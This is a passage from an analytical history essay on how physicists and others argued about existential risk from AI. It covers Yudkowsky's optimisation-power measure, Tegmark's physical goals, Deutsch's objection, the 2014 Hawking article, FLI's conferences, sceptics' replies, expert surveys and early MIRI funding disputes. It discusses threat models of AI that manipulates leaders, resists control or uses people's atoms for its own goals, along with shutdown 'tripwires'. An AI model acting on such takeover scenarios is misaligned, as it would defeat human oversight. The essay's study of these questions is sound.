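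The commenter's point may make Yudkowsky's literal claim defensible, since he said only that general relativity would be on the list. But to design working machines, as the humans in the story do, a mind has to know which of the many theories on the list is right. Even these brilliant humans have to revise their physics heavily when the third picture arrives. Much of the necessary data comes from experiments, and even a mind that thinks a million times faster has to wait for slow ones, such as those that involve growing cells.

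Computation is limited too. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, because no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. Even a version restricted to programs of 300 bits, about 38 typed characters, would have to test about 10⁹⁰ of them. The 10⁸⁵ operations in Bostrom's estimate for the whole cosmic endowment would not be enough to run each for a single step. A clever mind would search far more selectively, as Einstein did, but the theoretical limit doesn't show how good such shortcuts can be.

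### Steering into a small target

Yudkowsky also wanted a measure of what a mind can achieve. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he described a powerful intelligence as one that steers the future towards outcomes it prefers. To measure this, one ranks all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and counts how many are at least as good as the one it achieved:

optimisation power = log₂ (all outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

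An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, and each halving of the target adds another bit.

Boltzmann's formula for entropy also takes the logarithm of a count. Entropy is high when many arrangements look alike, whereas an outcome's optimisation score is high when very few arrangements would be as good. For example, very few arrangements of a car's atoms would work as well as the car does. Unlike the entropy of a gas, the optimisation score depends on what someone wants, so any beach would score extremely high for someone who wanted every pebble exactly where it lies.

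The score also depends on what would have happened anyway. A later review, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, therefore compares outcomes with a default, such as the expected outcome if the agent does nothing. Without this comparison, an umbrella seller, who benefits from rain, would be credited with causing it.

This definition made one part of the warning about AI clearer. It does not refer to wisdom or kindness, so it is easy to see how a system could be very capable and still want something terrible, as the orthogonality thesis holds. But a high score alone does not imply danger. Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes, people survive in half of them, and the AI's preferences have nothing to do with human survival. If the AI gets its favourite outcome, it scores 10 bits, and people still have an even chance of surviving.

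People's chance of surviving depends on the share of possible outcomes in which they survive, and on whether the AI's goal conflicts with their survival. That share is practically zero if we count every possible arrangement of the Earth's atoms, but it might be large if we count only the outcomes of plans that an AI trained by humans is likely to consider. The formula works with either set of outcomes, so choosing between them requires an argument about real AI systems.

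### Goals made of particles

Tegmark's 2014 paper "Friendly Artificial Intelligence: the Physics Challenge" treats everything, including people, as a physicist would, as an arrangement of particles. A final goal is then a preference for some arrangements over others. But people usually describe their goals with words such as "life" and "meaning", which physics does not define. Tegmark imagined an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It encourages kindness and churchgoing until it understands humans well enough to conclude that they have no souls. Its goal then has no meaning, and nobody can predict what it will do.

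Tegmark thought that only goals stated in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, were sure to stay well defined as an AI learned more. But humans appear to be a historical accident rather than the best way to maximise any such quantity, so an AI with one of these goals could probably achieve more of it by using our atoms for something else.

This is a serious difficulty for a machine that maximises a single formula without limit, but it is less clear that every mind needs such a goal. Doctors once explained illness by an imbalance of four bodily fluids. When they gave up that theory, they still wanted to cure people, and they worked out what that meant under the new one. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI would do this in the way its makers hope. The problem does not depend on particles, and Peter de Blanc, a researcher associated with the Singularity Institute, had described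 it in 2011 using simple mathematical models of an AI's beliefs.

### Deutsch's objection

In the essay "Creative Blocks" (2012), David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped to found quantum computing, argued that general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations. He agreed that machines can think, because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain, but he said that nobody yet knew how to program this ability. He rejected the idea that a mind is essentially a predictor that thinks by extrapolating from data or adjusting probabilities. For example, he had seen thousands of calendars, all with years beginning with 19, but was not surprised when the years began with 20, because he could explain how calendars work.

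Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner could still handle the calendar example, since a short program that counts years would also predict the change correctly. But the example points to a step the ideal leaves out, which is coming up with explanations. Solomonoff induction starts with every possible one, while a finite mind has to think of them.

Deutsch also disagreed about the danger. He argued that people can already understand anything that is understandable, given enough time and memory, so an artificial mind could be faster than humans but not beyond their comprehension. In his view, it would be a person, and trying to fix its thoughts in advance would be a form of slavery. His argument is only partly reassuring, because a person who thought thousands of times faster than everyone else could do great harm.

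An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues supports Deutsch's distinction between predicting and explaining. They trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws, and it learned to predict the orbits well. But according to Zhang Jiaxin's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, the model had not found the law of gravity and instead used a different, incorrect law for each planetary system.

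In *LLMs can't jump*, Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) took a similar view of large language models. He accepted that such a model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions. But he argued that it is "structurally incapable" of the leap that produced them, because Einstein had too little data to find them by spotting patterns.

AI has since become very good at proofs. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, lists results from that autumn, including a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Live Science (September 2026), in "Why would you ruin your career?", reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours, which is about a century of work for a single agent if all of them worked throughout. A computer had verified the proof of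 the Riemann hypothesis before any human expert understood it.

These results don't settle the dispute with Zahavy, since a proof starts from axioms that mathematicians already have. But proving and inventing overlap. When AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, Mullainathan called it real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions.

Today's AI systems don't much resemble Einstein in an armchair. They are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and they solve hard problems by making many attempts at once. Their training makes it easier to argue that they are dangerous, because an AI trained on physics textbooks does not need to work out gravity from an apple. It also starts with a detailed knowledge of people, whereas the humans in Yudkowsky's story had to infer their captors' psychology from pictures that arrived over thousands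 of years.

### A model that stops in 1911

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test close to Yudkowsky's original example. According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), developers would train an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity. Cheng Qian's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026) describes a version in which the training data stops in 1901 and the AI would have to make Einstein's discoveries of 1905, including special relativity.

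The 1911 version may be easier than it seems. Einstein had published his central idea, that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small closed room, in 1907, and in 1911 he published a first attempt at calculating how gravity bends light. A model that had read these papers would still need to find the right equations, but it would already have the idea behind them.

Several teams have trained language models on old texts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one called Machina Mirabilis on writing from before 1900. His prompts described experiments such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and even included Einstein's thought experiment about a man in a lift. According to Zhang, one of the model's answers said that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. The model mostly failed,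 producing text that imitated the language of old physics without connecting the ideas.

A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) explain that they trained it on English text from before 1931. Although that text predates digital computers, talkie could write some correct Python programs after seeing a few examples. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) puts talkie's training text at 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is far more data than three frames of video.

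Keeping later knowledge out of historical language models is difficult. Talkie sometimes gives correct answers to questions about the 1950s because archives contain misdated documents, although Levine and colleagues described such models as "contamination-free by construction". *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test of several historical models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The models generally kept to their cutoff dates, but the test could not rule out leaks. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date does not reliably remove later knowledge either.

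The failures so far are weak evidence about the best AI systems, because the historical models are much smaller and were trained on far less text. The best systems can't take the same test, since their training data already includes many accounts of general relativity. They could instead attempt a problem that physicists have not solved. In September 2025, Altman asked Deutsch about a future model that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

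## Physicists as public messengers, 2003 to 2017

Yudkowsky could only write about Einstein, but after 2003 famous physicists themselves warned about new technology in newspapers and on television. By 2014, AI had become one of their main subjects. AI researchers soon objected that a career in physics gave no special insight into intelligent machines.

### Rees's view from space

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. He told Vision, in *Our Fragile Future*, that he had been giving talks on arms control, the environment and the responsibilities of scientists for many years. In the book's most quoted line, he puts the odds that our present civilisation will survive to 2100 at "no better than 50-50". Tickell, who reviewed the book in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, had more faith in human good sense than Rees did.

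Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, granted that a cosmologist might seem an odd person to discuss practical dangers on Earth. He answered that most people know how long evolution has taken but still think of humanity as its end point, while cosmologists know that even more time lies ahead. He imagined aliens who have watched the Earth throughout its 4.5 billion years and seen almost no sudden changes apart from asteroid impacts and giant eruptions. Then, in the last millionth of that time, farming changes the vegetation. Within a further 50 years, carbon dioxide rises unusually fast, the planet starts to emit radio waves, and small metal objects fly off into space. The aliens could have predicted that the swelling sun would destroy the Earth in another six billion years, but probably not these recent changes. Rees asked whether they would next see silence, or life spreading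 outwards through the galaxy.

Astronomy tells Rees how much future there is to lose, which is also what it told Bostrom in the same year. It doesn't tell him that the present century is the dangerous one. For that he relied on biology and computing, and above all on the fear that a single embittered person might one day be able to release an engineered virus. Suppose that a million people could each cause a global catastrophe, and that each had a one in a million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them would is

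1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

Rees thought such a world might be too unstable ever to come about, because many smaller outrages would damage society first.

The essay barely mentions AI. The book does count super-intelligent robots among the threats, according to The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, which called the 50:50 odds "pretty much guesswork". Rees did not derive those odds from a calculation like the one about nitrogen in the atmosphere. He gave the later campaign about AI a respectable public precedent by saying plainly, as a leading scientist, that new technology might end civilisation.

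### A taxi in Copenhagen

In the summer of 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Price (2013) recalls in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. In 2012 they and Rees launched the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

None of the three did research on AI, but all had some connection with physics. Price had written a book about the direction of time, and Tallinn had trained in theoretical physics in Estonia, according to Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*. The Berggruen Institute's profile *Huw Price* traces Price's interest in the subject to the chance meeting with Tallinn, so physics does not seem to have brought him to it.

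British tabloids called Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk the "centre for Terminator studies". In her survey of the British press, Nerlich found that the centre and Rees dominated discussion of AI and existential risk for some time afterwards. By May 2014, Hawking, Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell sat on the centre's advisory board, according to a Cambridge notice by Moss (2014).

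### The article of 2014

Tegmark's New Year's resolution for 2014 was to stop complaining about things without seriously considering what he could do to change them. That spring he founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna, and Tallinn. About thirty people came to the first meeting, at the Tegmarks' house on 15 March, and agreed that the institute should first try to make AI safety research mainstream. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, suggested a newspaper article. As Tegmark tells it, he then recruited Hawking, whom he knew, and Russell, whom he had never met.

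The New York Times and many other American papers turned the article down, so Tegmark posted it on his blog at the Huffington Post in April. The site's founder put it at the top of the front page. The Independent printed a version on 1 May as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. The headline referred to a Hollywood film then in cinemas and named Hawking but no other author.

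The article is short and makes four main claims about advanced AI.

| Claim | Field it belongs to | Support in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Matter can compute better than human brains do | Physics | No physical law forbids it |
| Machines could improve their own design repeatedly | Computer science | Good's argument of 1965 |
| People may be unable to control such machines | Computer science | Imagined cases, such as machines that manipulate leaders |
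| Hardly anyone is studying the problem | Neither | The names of four small nonprofits |

The three physicists could vouch for the first claim, which few critics disputed. The warning depends far more on the third, but the article doesn't explain why a clever machine should be hard to control. It leaves out the best argument from Russell's own field, Wiener's point that the goal people give a machine may not be what they want.

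The article's most memorable passage compares AI to aliens. Hawking and colleagues asked whether we would just reply, "OK, call us when you get here" if a superior civilisation told us it would arrive in a few decades. This is a good answer to the view that a danger some decades away can wait, because nobody would put off preparing for such a visit. The comparison also encourages readers to picture AI as a stranger with unknown intentions instead of a tool, without suggesting that the stranger is malicious.

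But the comparison assumes much of what people dispute. The aliens are coming whatever we do and have announced roughly when they will arrive, whereas superintelligence will exist only if people build it, and nobody knows when they will be able to. Its makers can also study it and try to shape its goals as they go, while we could do very little about the character of approaching aliens. That difference is the main reason the research proposed in the article might work. Readers who took the comparison literally might think about defences and forget that people could also decide not to build superintelligence.

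The article in The Independent names four nonprofits. One was Tegmark's own, and he, Hawking and Russell advised another. The notes beneath the article list the four men's professorships, prizes and books but not these ties. The article's complaint about neglect was fair, but the article also advertised the nonprofits.

Tegmark credits the Huffington Post's front page with starting a wave of coverage that lasted for the rest of the year and drew in Elon Musk and Bill Gates. He is not a neutral witness, though. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared only a few months after the article, and Musk was recommending that book when he tweeted on 2 August that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In Nerlich's newspaper searches, coverage rose markedly about three years later. The article probably helped make the subject respectable, but nobody can separate its effect from the book's.

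### Hawking on the BBC

In December 2014 the BBC interviewed Hawking about the new system he used to speak, which learned from his past writing to suggest his next word. Asked about this software, he said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he expected such an AI to redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, while humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", would be unable to compete.

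The first part of Hawking's statement is Good's intelligence explosion, and the second is about biology. Neither concerns black holes or the early universe, the subjects on which Hawking was an authority. The biological part is also weaker than it sounds, because people improve mainly by learning. Tegmark estimates that the connections in a brain can store about 100,000 times as much information as the DNA a person is born with, and he regards biological evolution as almost irrelevant to what humanity can now do. A stronger argument would have been that nobody can enlarge or copy a human brain the way engineers can enlarge or copy a computer.

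Newspapers reported the remark largely because of who had made it. Gulf News' *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence ‘could spell end of human race’* introduced him as the "world's most brilliant living scientist". For an opposing view, the BBC turned to Rollo Carpenter, who had built the chatbot Cleverbot and expected AI to be a force for good. But Carpenter also said that we can't know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us, ignore us or conceivably destroy us. Hawking had said only that AI could end the human race, so the two men's views were closer than the headlines suggested.

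Hawking later made roughly the argument missing from the 2014 article. Nerlich quotes him as saying in 2017 that the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence", since a very capable system whose goals differ from ours would be extremely good at achieving them.

### Puerto Rico without the press

In the autumn of 2014 Musk spoke at MIT for an hour, almost entirely about space. At the end a student asked about AI, and Musk answered that "we are summoning the demon". Tegmark was dismayed that most of the media reported only that remark. He was planning a conference to bring AI researchers together with the people who worried about their work. He decided to keep journalists out and to forbid participants from revealing who had said what.

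The conference took place in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. Its scientific organising committee, listed in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), had eleven members. Nine came from AI, including all three founders of DeepMind, and the other two were an economist and Tegmark. The sessions covered law, economics, routes to human-level AI, and whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". The physicists were there as hosts, and no session covered cosmology or the arguments about galaxies and entropy.

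Soon afterwards FLI published an open letter on AI research. According to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, Russell and Tegmark had drafted it with the institute's Daniel Dewey. In *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), CSER counted over 70 early signatories, including Tom Dietterich, the president of the main American association of AI researchers, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. The total eventually passed 8,000. Tegmark thought the letter made it harder to claim that people concerned about AI safety knew nothing about AI.

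The signatures are limited evidence of concern about extinction, though, because people could sign the letter simply because they wanted self-driving cars to be reliable. The letter called on researchers to aim for beneficial AI rather than just more powerful AI, and by Tegmark's account its most alarming word was "pitfalls".

The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 newsletter* (2015) lists fifteen outlets that covered the letter, from the BBC to Industry Week. One outlet reported in its headline that Musk and Hawking had signed "in Hopes of Preventing Robot Uprising". Neither man had drafted the letter, which did not mention robots rising up. Hawking's fame drew attention to a cautious document that AI researchers had helped write, but many readers probably took it for a warning about robots like those in films.

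### Agreement at Asilomar

FLI's second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced a list of 23 principles. The organisers surveyed everyone present and kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent supported. One is that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Another is that they must plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Tegmark believed that the Puerto Rico meeting, two years earlier, could never have adopted these principles.

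More than a thousand AI researchers later signed the principles. The organisers chose the guests, so the 90 per cent figure is a poor estimate of support in the field. But not all the guests were allies. They included Andrew Ng, the best-known sceptic in the industry, and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook. Rees also attended, as did Lawrence Krauss, who had argued years before that thought must end in an accelerating universe.

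### Brooks and the people who don't work in AI

Rodney Brooks had run MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In November 2014, he said in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that the alarm was coming from prominent people "in tech but not AI". He repeated the complaint in July 2017 in response to Musk's call for regulation, and *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017) records him naming Hawking and Rees. He said that people who do work in AI know how hard it is to turn anything into a working product. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reports that Brooks proposed regulating the self-driving system in Musk's own cars first.

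Brooks also made arguments that did not depend on anyone's profession. He wrote that a program that can label pictures of cats does not know what a cat is, and that nothing in deep learning gives a machine goals of its own. A Roomba can find dirt but doesn't know that people exist. A hostile AI would have to understand the world, handle objects better than people do and outwit them. Brooks expected each of these to be much harder than getting an aircraft to land on a branch like a bird, which had taken over a century. He thought building such an AI would most likely take centuries.

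He supported this with a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found no difference between experts' predictions and other people's. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. But if experts are no better than outsiders at forecasting AI, Hawking's lack of experience in the field is no reason to ignore him on timing, and Brooks's own experience is no reason to accept his forecast of centuries. Even so, Brooks told Tegmark in December 2014 that human-level AI would certainly not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. When Tegmark asked whether he meant 99 per cent, Brooks replied, "No wimpy 99%. 100%."

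Brooks thought that with spectacular luck AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years. Humphries reports that twelve years later AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This does not quite refute Brooks, since proving a theorem is not the same as having purposes, but it makes his view that the field moves slowly hard to trust.

Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes a sharper objection from Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. He argued that the frightening picture of AI wrongly "equates intelligence with autonomy". A chess program can play superbly without ever deciding to do anything else. The distinction is sound, but it protects people only as long as developers keep intelligence and autonomy separate, and they have since worked hard to build agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

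### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, also used a comparison from space, but to explain his scepticism. In 2015 he told Splinter, in *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said people might face that problem hundreds of years from now, but he saw nothing useful to do about it today. According to Fortune (2016), he said a year later that he did not object to committees on the subject but would not want to sit on one.

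Ng's image of Mars and the alien analogy in the 2014 article both compare AI to a situation in space where the right response is obvious, and imply that AI calls for the same response. The aliens arrive all at once within decades, while Mars fills up slowly, centuries from now, with plenty of time to notice. Accepting either comparison means accepting its timetable, but neither provides evidence for that timetable.

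If superintelligence is A years away and learning to control it will take S years, work has to begin within A − S years. Ng would be right to wait if superintelligence were 300 years away and the work took 40, but if it were 50 years away, the work would have to begin within ten. His view depends on A being large, which he supported by pointing out that translation programs had read far more text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated worse. This suggested to him that human-level AI would need quite different methods. He also assumed that nobody could do useful work yet, which the Puerto Rico meeting tried to answer with a list of research problems.

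### Etzioni asks the experts

Both sides claimed to know what AI researchers thought, so in 2016 Etzioni asked them. The American AI association sent 193 of its fellows one question on his behalf, which gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty replied. The numbers of people below are calculated from the percentages in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

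| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked the experts about threats. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and found that Etzioni was counting him among the unworried. By the same reasoning, Dafoe and Russell wrote, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that Etzioni could just as well have reported that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

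Bostrom had asked about the outcome in his own survey, which is a better question. Of the most-cited AI researchers who replied, more than half gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. But "bad" covers much more than extinction, and people who care about a subject may be more likely to answer a survey on it.

Dafoe and Russell also used an example from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that the leading expert in a field can be wrong about what it will soon achieve, though not how often this happens, since people remember Rutherford's remark because he was wrong. It was still a fitting reply to Brooks and Ng, who were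 asking the public to trust the people who build the technology.

In a brief response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but left most of the dispute unresolved.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a larger survey from the same year, asked the question more directly. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would turn out extremely bad. Nearly half wanted more work on safety, and 11 per cent thought the field already gave it too much priority. Brooks was right that most of his colleagues did not expect disaster, but the typical researcher did not rule it out.

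### Borrowed authority

Most newspaper readers cannot check an argument about self-improving machines, so they have to consider who is making it. Hawking's standing was good evidence that no law of physics forbids such machines, but no evidence of when anyone would build one or whether its makers could control it. An editor who printed his warning under the words "most brilliant living scientist" encouraged readers to overlook this limit. Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* reasonably objected that even Musk and Hawking did not necessarily have a solid understanding of AI.

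Physicists did have another kind of relevant experience, because their field had built the atomic bomb and some of them had spent decades arguing about how scientists should behave when their work becomes dangerous. Rees came to the subject through arms control, and in the Future of Life Institute's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam*, Tegmark remembered Hawking for warning about nuclear weapons as well as AI. Such experience qualifies someone to say that researchers should think about consequences early, but not to say how large the danger from AI is.

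On that point, Russell's signature counted for more than the other three combined. He knew the field, he had something to lose in it, and Tegmark had not met him before asking him to sign. If the critics had applied their own rule fairly, they would have directed readers to him. Instead they kept talking about Musk and Hawking. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* complained in 2015 that whenever someone named respectable people who were worried, the critics replied that these were not the real experts.

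Physics and AI research were also less separate than Brooks implied. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, went to Asilomar as an AI researcher at OpenAI and a co-author of a well-known paper on practical safety problems. His doctorate is in physics, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar bios* (2017).

In 2023, Brooks's complaint stopped being an accurate description of who was worried. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most modern AI, left Google that May and began to warn of existential risk. At the end of the month, hundreds of executives and academics, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yoshua Bengio also signed, but LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with him and Hinton, did not. Brooks remained unimpressed. *The Myth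 Buster* reports that he told Newsweek that language models "don't know what's true".

Support from better-qualified people does not show that the physicists were right about the size of the risk, and the company heads who signed in 2023 had products to sell. But because the warning's supporters now include some of the people who know the technology best, anyone who wants to dismiss it has to answer its arguments. Rees, meanwhile, had become one of the calmer voices. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (Rees, 2015), he wrote that the dispute was about AI's "rate of travel, not the direction of travel". In June 2023, a few days after the AI researchers' statement about extinction, he told readers of The Independent that AI was a threat on the scale of a pandemic but would not bring the death of humanity.

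## Research agendas and grants: did cosmic arguments set the priorities?

A small group of people chose which AI risk problems to study and which projects to fund, and they gave their reasons in mission statements, reviews and research agendas. If arguments about billions of galaxies and 10⁵⁸ future lives drove the work, they should appear among those reasons. Their absence is weaker evidence than their presence, because a writer can leave out an argument that would put readers off.

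### An institute founded to build superintelligence

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, published in January 2000, sets a target date of 2010 and explains why 2005 would be better. That July he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant having goals compatible with human welfare. In 2001 the institute began to accept tax-deductible donations. Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the Singularity. The institute was also starting to promote Friendly AI to other projects, so its plan still combined speed with safety.

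Yudkowsky's priorities changed when he realised, some time between 2000 and 2003, that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. This is a claim about minds, close to what Bostrom later called the orthogonality thesis. The size of the universe does not by itself explain the change, because it is a reason to build a superintelligence sooner if you expect it to be good, and a reason for care if you expect it to be indifferent.

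The institute's official purpose was slow to reflect this change. In 2007 the institute changed it to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI, and in 2010 added improving humanity's chance of surviving future technologies. The 2013 version was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, though it still allowed the institute to build such a system itself "as necessary". None of these versions mentions space or the number of future lives. They are short statements on a tax form, so they don't show what the founders discussed among themselves. But at least some of the money came for reasons that had little to do with cosmology, since several of the larger donors first heard of the institute through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

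### Karnofsky turns down the tiny chance

Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar and was then known for recommending health programmes in poor countries. He wrote for GiveWell (2010) that AI brought enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think the Singularity Institute was a good use of a donor's money.

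The next year Karnofsky put his doubts to Jaan Tallinn, one of its donors, in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn wanted researchers to develop tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave unexpectedly. Tallinn admitted that nobody knew how long it would be before anyone needed them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his concern.

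In May 2012 Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. His main objections concerned engineering:

- **Untested designs.** Suppose that the institute built an AI it believed to be Friendly, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof. Karnofsky still gave a more than 90 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI would cause, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.
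- **Tools and agents.** Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides what to do. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work like this by default. He thought that the institute, by planning for an AI that acts on its own conclusions, was encouraging the more dangerous design.
- **Irrelevance.** He gave a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out not to matter, since AI would probably develop in ways nobody had foreseen.

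Companies have since built agents on purpose because customers want them, so Karnofsky's second objection was a poor forecast, though still a reasonable account of which design is safer.

The institute's supporters often told Karnofsky that its goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's mugging, and said that the institute's most prominent people, including Yudkowsky, rejected it too. Although this was the argument that relied most on the size of the future, Karnofsky, a major critic of the institute, still considered reducing the risk of human extinction a promising cause. He suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in a fund until better organisations appeared.

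Karnofsky had also complained that the institute spent most of its time on things other than AI and had lost more than a fifth of a year's budget to theft in 2009. Luke Muehlhauser, its director, read a draft of the critique and agreed with many of the complaints. The institute sold its annual conference in December 2012, renamed itself MIRI, and in April 2013 announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematical research. Muehlhauser had taken over before the critique appeared, so he may have planned some of this anyway.

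### Beckstead's ten billion years

Cosmic stakes are central to Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, a philosophy dissertation at Rutgers University. Beckstead argued that what matters most, from a global perspective, is how the next millions, billions and trillions of years go. He thought it overconfident to give humanity or its successors less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If they do survive that long, he gave at least a 1 per cent chance that they will settle other stars and last until the longest-lived ones burn out, 100 trillion years from now. The expected length of the future is then at least

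0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years

Without space travel, the same method gives an expected future of 10 million years, which is 1 per cent of a billion. Including space travel makes the expected future a thousand times longer, but even the smaller figure is about 2,000 times the length of recorded history. Both figures assume a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, the kind of assumption that Thorstad later criticized.

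Beckstead calculated the value of history by dividing it into long periods and adding up how well each one goes. He supported adding the values this way with a story in which world leaders decide to build a system for deflecting asteroids. Scientists then discover that a great many people lived wonderful lives long ago in an unreachable part of the universe. It would be absurd for the leaders to conclude that the system matters less because the universe has already contained so much good, but that conclusion follows if extra good periods count for less and less.

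The argument changed Beckstead's own priorities. He came to think that reducing suffering on factory farms was much less important relative to other causes than he had believed, because he expected it to have little effect on the far future. But the argument did not lead him specifically to AI. In a short list of threats, he named climate change, bioterrorism and nuclear war, and covered AI only under "dangerous future technologies". He also thought that better education or political institutions might do as much for the far future as work on any single danger. He spent two chapters on the problem of tiny chances of enormous rewards but had no solution to it.

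*Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, an interview that MIRI published (Muehlhauser 2013), discusses a different idea from physics, the "block universe". In this view, which Muehlhauser called the default among physicists, no moment is specially "now", and future people exist in the same way as present people. Muehlhauser said that ideas like this had changed his mind about how much future people matter, and that he usually began with this one when trying to persuade others.

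Beckstead answered that the block universe defeats only person-affecting views that count only people who exist at present. Other versions give less weight to people whose existence depends on what we choose, and don't refer to the present. Even someone who cares only about people alive today can mean "today" in the ordinary sense, as when giving the world's population. Muehlhauser conceded that he used the block universe to prompt an intuition, not as an argument. An idea from physics had therefore helped persuade the head of MIRI to care about the far future, though it gave little logical support for doing so.

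Beckstead had been a summer analyst at GiveWell and later joined Open Philanthropy, the large funder that grew out of it. He could therefore make the far-future argument directly to grantmakers.

### MIRI's agenda of 2014

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) appeared on 23 December, ten days before the Puerto Rico conference. The agenda itself, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), describes the stakes as an "enormous impact upon humanity" and bases its argument for danger on the instrumental convergence thesis.

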